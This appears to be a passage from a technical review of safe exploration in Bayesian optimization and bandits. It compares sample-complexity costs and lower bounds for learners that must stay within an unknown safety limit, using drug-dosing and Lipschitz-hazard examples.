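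Vignola and colleagues keep the norm bound but apply it to the difference between the true system and a simulator. This makes B easier to interpret, although a measured discrepancy still gives only a lower bound. Their learner tests each policy on sampled models of the system, and the number of models the guarantee requires grows very quickly with B. For a one-dimensional system and δ = 0.05, it is at least 21 with B = 2 and more than 800,000 with B = 5. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, so here too the practical settings differ from the proven ones.

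### Guarantees without assumptions about the hazard

*Conformal prediction* is meant to work without a model of the function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses an online form of it to set the safe region. In the basic online form, with a target error rate of 5%, the learner widens its band by 0.95 units after each miss and narrows it by 0.05 units after each success, so one miss balances 19 successes. If more than one in 20 predictions miss, the band widens until misses become rarer.

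This controls the long-run share of misses for any hazard, even one that changes over time. But the learner can detect that its band is too narrow only after a miss, and the first miss may be the accident it was supposed to avoid. The method therefore suits violations mild enough that some can be tolerated. It can't give a strict joint guarantee, for the same reason that no learner can when the options are unrelated.

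### What the bandit results assume instead

Besides linearity, Camilleri and colleagues assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known level and that the unknown parameter vectors are fixed and have a length of at most 1. The limit on length is a norm bound, because linear functions form the function space of the kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, and a function's norm in that space is the length of its parameter vector. This length is also the fastest rate at which the function can change, so in a linear model the norm bound B and the Lipschitz constant L are the same number. For a drug, that number is the toxicity per unit of dose, which a doctor may be able to bound.

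If one of these premises fails, BESIDE may recommend a bad option, but its measurements were never required to be safe. In a trial that must use only safe doses, a false premise can harm patients. Suppose the toxicity at dose a is a + a², and the limit is 1. Exact readings at a dose of 0.2 give a toxicity of 0.24, or 1.2 per unit of dose. A learner that assumes toxicity is proportional to dose then certifies a dose of 1/1.2, or about 0.83, as safe, but the true toxicity there is 1.53.

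Checking for curvature beforehand takes many readings at low doses. Toxicity per unit of dose is 1.1 at a dose of 0.1 and 1.2 at a dose of 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs about 50,000 readings at each dose before this difference reaches two standard errors.

Raising the dose in stages gives some protection. Under SafeBAI-Linear's formulas, a learner with exact readings in this trial would raise the dose from 0.2 to 0.27, 0.46, 0.58 and 0.59, approaching the largest safe dose of 0.62 from below. It measures the slope again at each new dose, which lets it detect the curvature. The protection is not guaranteed, since an unlucky first batch could still send the learner straight to 0.83. Safe-LinGapE lacks this protection, because a long forced phase at the lowest level would give it a precise estimate of the wrong slope.

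## How many extra samples safety costs

A safety limit can raise the number of measurements in three ways. The learner has to locate the limit, which takes measurements even if unsafe trials do no harm. It may have to measure at safe settings where the signal is weak. It also has to work outwards from the seed, certifying that each new setting is safe before measuring there. The totals for particular algorithms combine these effects, but simple examples separate them.

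### Four learners and two drugs

In the two-drug trial, drug A has an effect of 1.0 and a toxicity of 1.0 per unit of dose, drug B has an effect of 0.9 and a toxicity of 1.5, and the toxicity limit is 1. The noise variance is 1 and the permitted error probability is 5%. The table compares four learners that must name the better drug. The second column gives the average number of patients needed to rule out the hardest false world.

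| Learner | Minimum patients | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both largest safe doses | 132 | Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound |
| May give any dose up to 1.5 | 65 | Camilleri and colleagues' lower bound, for a harder task |
| May give only safe doses, but isn't told that they are safe | 217 | Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues, which gives 21 |
| Must certify every dose itself | At least 217 | Corollary 1 of Wang and colleagues, an upper bound |

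The first learner only has to compare effects of 1.0 and 0.6, so this is ordinary best-arm identification.

The second learner knows less than the first but needs half as many patients, because it can use high doses, which give stronger readings. A patient on 1.5 units supplies 0.041 units of evidence against the false world that is hardest to rule out, more than three times as much as a patient on the largest safe dose. However, this trial overdoses all 65 patients. With no ceiling on the dose, one patient per drug would be enough. The lower bound of Camilleri and colleagues also allows unsafe doses during the trial, but their learner has to name a safe option, which here means both a drug and a dose. That is harder than naming only the drug, and it is impossible if the best dose on the list is exactly at the safety limit.

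Unlike the first learner, the third has to estimate the toxicity slopes, so the difference between 132 and 217 comes from having to learn where the limit lies.

The relative increase can be much larger. If both drugs were ten times as effective and equally toxic, the first learner's minimum would fall to about 1.3 patients, but the third learner's would fall only to 86, because a small error in estimating the largest safe dose would now cause a large error in estimating the best safe effect. Both numbers still grow as 1/gap² when the drugs become harder to tell apart, so learning the limit multiplies the number of patients by a factor that does not depend on the gap.

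The fourth learner has less freedom than the third, so it needs at least about as many patients. SafeBAI-Linear used 11,338 in this example with exact estimates. Wang and colleagues prove no lower bound that includes the patients needed to certify doses, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 217 and 11,338 comes from the safety requirement and how much from the algorithm.

### What weak readings cost

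As in the dosing trial, the learner divides a reading at dose a by a to estimate the toxicity slope h, which magnifies the noise at low doses. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a standard error of w in the slope takes

n = σ² / (a²w²)

readings, or a hundred times as many at one tenth of the full dose. The same factor applies to comparing drugs. If the third learner could never exceed a tenth of each largest safe dose, its minimum would rise from 217 patients to 21,700.

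A learner that can raise the dose avoids most of this cost. Suppose it takes n readings at dose a and adds a margin of three standard errors. If the estimate is exact, the new certified dose is

a · c / (a·h + 3σ/√n)

Far below the limit, a·h is negligible, so each batch of n patients multiplies the dose by c√n/(3σ). With c = σ = 1, a batch of 36 patients roughly doubles the dose, whether it starts at 0.001 or 0.1. With a toxicity slope of 1, nine such batches, or 324 patients, raise the dose from 0.001 to 0.25. Certifying 0.25 directly from readings at 0.001 would take a million patients.

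With a very low seed dose, the number of extra patients is therefore proportional only to the logarithm of the dose increase needed. The corresponding term in Wang and colleagues' bound grows faster because SafeBAI-Linear quadruples its batch size even while the dose is far below the limit.

If the only seed is a dose of zero, the learner cannot start. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives the general version of this example, in which the hazard is linear with an unknown slope and zero is the only action known to be safe. Readings at zero are pure noise, so the learner never certifies any other action, even though linear functions are among the easiest to learn.

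Sometimes an option can never be tested safely at its full level, so its readings stay weak. In the test of Safe-LinGapE, the most informative option was safe only up to half its full level, and the experiment took 2.2 times as long as one that ignored safety. In a linear model, if every option is safe at a fraction p of its full level, 1/p² readings at that level give as much information as one reading at full level. Safety therefore multiplies the number of readings needed by at most 1/p², however small the gap between the options is.

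### Working outwards from the seed

With only a Lipschitz bound, strong readings at one setting do not certify distant settings as safe. Suppose the hazard changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the learner must cover a distance D over which the safety gap is constant at s.

At each stop, the learner takes n readings, which determine the hazard to within w = 3σ/√n. If the average is exact, it can certify settings up to (s − w)/L further on. Precise readings are expensive and rough ones make the steps short. The number of readings per unit of distance is

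(9σ²/w²) · L/(s − w)

which is smallest at w = 2s/3. Each step then covers a distance of s/(3L) and takes 20.25σ²/s² readings, so the whole journey takes

60.75σ² · LD/s³

With L = 0.5, D = 10, s = 0.5 and σ = 1, the learner needs 30 steps of 81 readings each, or 2,430 readings in all. Halving the safety gap to 0.25 doubles the number of steps and quadruples the readings per step, for a total of 19,440. A learner that could test the far end directly would need only 36 readings to certify it in the first case and 144 in the second.

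The general bound for SafeBAI-Monotonic, Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues, has the same form. For each accuracy ε, the number of steps is the length of the dose range over which the safety gap falls from 6ε to ε, divided by ε. The bound multiplies this number by 1/ε², for the patients at each step. Where toxicity stays nearly flat over a long range of doses, the result is the length of that range divided by ε³.

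The result is different if the hazard rises steadily towards the limit, so that the safety gap shrinks by m per unit of distance, where m is at most L. Each step of length s/(3L) multiplies the gap by 1 − m/(3L). If m = L, the gap falls by a third at each step and the next step takes 2.25 times as many readings, so more than half of all the readings go into the last step. To certify a setting with a safety gap of ε, the learner needs about 16σ²/ε² readings in total, less than twice the 9σ²/ε² it would need if it could test that setting directly.

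When the hazard rises more slowly than L allows, the learner takes more steps at each distance from the limit. With m = L/10, the total is about 290σ²/ε² readings. The constant is much larger, but the total still grows as 1/ε², as it does without the safety constraint.

### Constants, rates and settings out of reach

Whether safety changes the rate depends on how the hazard behaves between the seed and the best setting. In the proportional dosing trial, the learner has to climb only once, so safety changes only constants and lower-order terms. The same holds for a Lipschitz hazard that reaches the limit with nonzero slope.

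If the hazard instead levels off as it reaches the limit, like the top of a parabola, the learner has to take many short steps where each step needs the most readings. The total number of readings then grows as 1/ε^2.5, so reducing ε tenfold multiplies it by 316 instead of 100. On a long flat stretch close to the limit, the total grows as 1/s³.

A hump in the hazard between the seed and the best setting can have any of these effects, depending on its height. In this variant of the earlier example with an unsafe gap, the learner starts at x = 0, where the hazard is 0, and the best setting is at x = 8. The hazard rises linearly to a peak at x = 5, then falls at the same rate. The limit is 1, L is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1. The table uses the step lengths above, with exact averages.

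| Peak hazard | Readings to reach x = 8 safely | Readings to certify x = 8 by direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 830 | 14 |
| 0.90 | about 17,000 | 22 |
| 0.95 | about 64,000 | 23 |
| 1.00 | out of reach | 25 |
| 1.25 | out of reach | 36 |

The best setting is well below the limit in every row, so testing it directly would be easy. Nearly all the readings are needed to certify the peak. Halving the safety gap there from 0.10 to 0.05 almost quadruples the number of readings, and when the gap reaches zero, no number is enough. A user who sees the certified region growing very slowly therefore can't tell whether the settings ahead are unsafe or safe by a small margin.

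A smooth Gaussian process model with the right kernel can reduce the number of samples needed to expand the safe set, because measurements well inside the set also help predict the constraint beyond its edge. In the information-gain bound of Prajapat and colleagues, distance affects the sample count through γ_n rather than through the number of Lipschitz steps.

### What the existing lower bounds leave out

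The table's figure of 17,000 readings is for one plan. Only a lower bound that holds for every safe learner would show that safety itself requires many extra samples, and most published bounds cover a different problem.

Camilleri and colleagues, and Cai and Kandasamy, bound the number of measurements for learners that may test any option, safe or not. Camilleri and colleagues' bound leaves out the search for the easier way to rule out each option. They show that BESIDE still scales much like the bound when the best option has a wide safety gap, or when a series of slightly worse options with wider gaps approaches it in value. Such a series would also help a learner that may test only safe options, but neither result covers that kind of learner.

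Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues applies to a learner restricted to safe doses, but it does not count the samples needed to raise the dose towards the limit. They also note that the SafeOpt and StageOpt papers give no lower bound. Shang and colleagues write that the lower bound with safety constraints "is not clear". They give this as a reason for building on LinGapE, since some competing methods derive their sampling rule from the lower bound.

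### A lower bound for careful expansion

These results come from comparing the true world with a false one, and the same method also works for a learner that must sample safely. Suppose the settings lie on a line, the hazard is Lipschitz, the noise variance is 1, and the setting y has a safety gap of s. The permitted failure probability is still 5%.

1. Suppose that in the true world, the learner measures at y or beyond with probability at least 95%.
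2. In a false world, the hazard is the same until a distance of about s/L before y. It then climbs at rate L and stays just above the limit from y onwards. Measuring at y or beyond is now a violation, so the learner may do so with probability at most 5%.
3. To behave so differently in the two worlds, the learner has to collect at least 2.65 units of evidence before it passes y. Only readings from the last stretch of length s/L supply any, and each supplies at most s²/2.
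4. The learner therefore needs an average of at least 5.3/s² readings in that stretch.

A flat section of length D contains about LD/s separate stretches of this kind, and each needs its own readings. Every safe learner that crosses the section therefore needs at least about

5.3 · LD/s³

readings. This has the same form as the cost of the step-by-step plan. The constants differ by a factor of about 11, so a better plan might save a good deal, but it cannot avoid the dependence on 1/s³. Under a Lipschitz bound alone, careful expansion really is expensive. In the hump example with a peak of 0.90, the argument gives at least 530 readings just to pass the peak, compared with 22 for testing the best setting directly.

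For the dosing trial, the same argument gives a much less discouraging answer. Before a learner gives a dose with a safety gap of s, it has to rule out a toxicity slope that would make the dose unsafe. This takes at least 5.3/s² patients on that drug, but the learner doesn't need separate patients for every stretch, because one slope determines the toxicity at all doses. It can also stay a little below the limit. At 80% of the largest safe dose, the safety gap is 0.2, so certifying the dose takes at least 133 patients per drug. Their readings also help to compare the drugs.

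If the patients are split about equally between the drugs, the two requirements together suggest that the whole trial needs at least about 320 patients, compared with 217 for the learner that is told which doses are safe. These bounds don't rule out a safe algorithm that needs a few hundred patients where SafeBAI-Linear needs thousands.

### When the learner must be safe in every round

Sridharan and Yoo prove a lower bound for learners that must obey an unknown constraint in every round. They measure regret, so their learner is evaluated on its losses throughout the experiment and never has to name a best option.

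Their result concerns a set of actions with three properties: every action in it is safe, every action in it has a loss at least Δ higher than that of the best safe action, and even exact knowledge of the hazard throughout the set would not certify any action outside it. A learner that starts with such a set and takes only certified actions can never leave it, so its regret after T rounds is at least ΔT. This is the unreachable case, and the bound holds even if the learner knows every action's loss in advance.

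Sridharan and Yoo state the result for any learner that is safe with high probability, which is too broad. Suppose there are 100 better actions outside the set, and the learner knows that at most one of them is unsafe. It can't certify any of them, but if it picks one at random and stays with it, it breaks the limit with probability at most 1%. That satisfies a 99% joint safety requirement and avoids the regret. The proof needs the stricter condition that the learner takes only actions it has certified.

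They also give a test for recognising this situation during learning. In each round, the test compares an action that might be safe with the certified action that replaces it. The replacement may have a higher loss, but measuring it may also give information about the hazard. If the extra loss keeps exceeding, on average, a fixed multiple of the remaining uncertainty, the learner is stuck and its regret grows in proportion to T. The theorem is asymptotic, so it separates reachable from unreachable problems without giving the number of measurements needed when expansion is slow but possible.

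The difficulty disappears if only the total violation over time has to stay small, because the learner can take actions that might be safe. A large violation can happen only where the hazard is still very uncertain, and a reading is informative there. Sridharan and Yoo show that the ordinary tools for learning losses and hazards are enough in this case.

For linear losses and one linear constraint, they also show that strict safety need not change the rate. Their learner takes the action that an ordinary algorithm proposes and scales it down until it is certified. Its regret grows as d√T/b, apart from logarithms, where d is the number of dimensions and b is the radius of the ball of actions known to be safe at the start. An earlier method, which explored first and only then used what it had learned, had a bound that grew as T^(2/3). To bring the average loss within ε of the best, the older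 bound requires on the order of 1/ε³ rounds and the new one 1/ε². The slower rate came from the method, not from safety. A smaller seed still raises the new bound, but only through the factor 1/b. (In this model, the learner sees the losses of all actions after each round, so only the hazard has to be learned from the actions it takes.)

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reports a similar pattern for agents that explore an environment before anyone specifies a reward. The constraint limits expected hazard, and the agent starts with a policy that is below the limit by a margin κ. The proof gives an upper bound on the number of early episodes in which the agent can only follow this policy. The bound grows as 1/κ² but depends on the target accuracy only through a logarithm, so these episodes become a small part of the total at high accuracy.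 The margin must be positive, because the bound is infinite when κ = 0.
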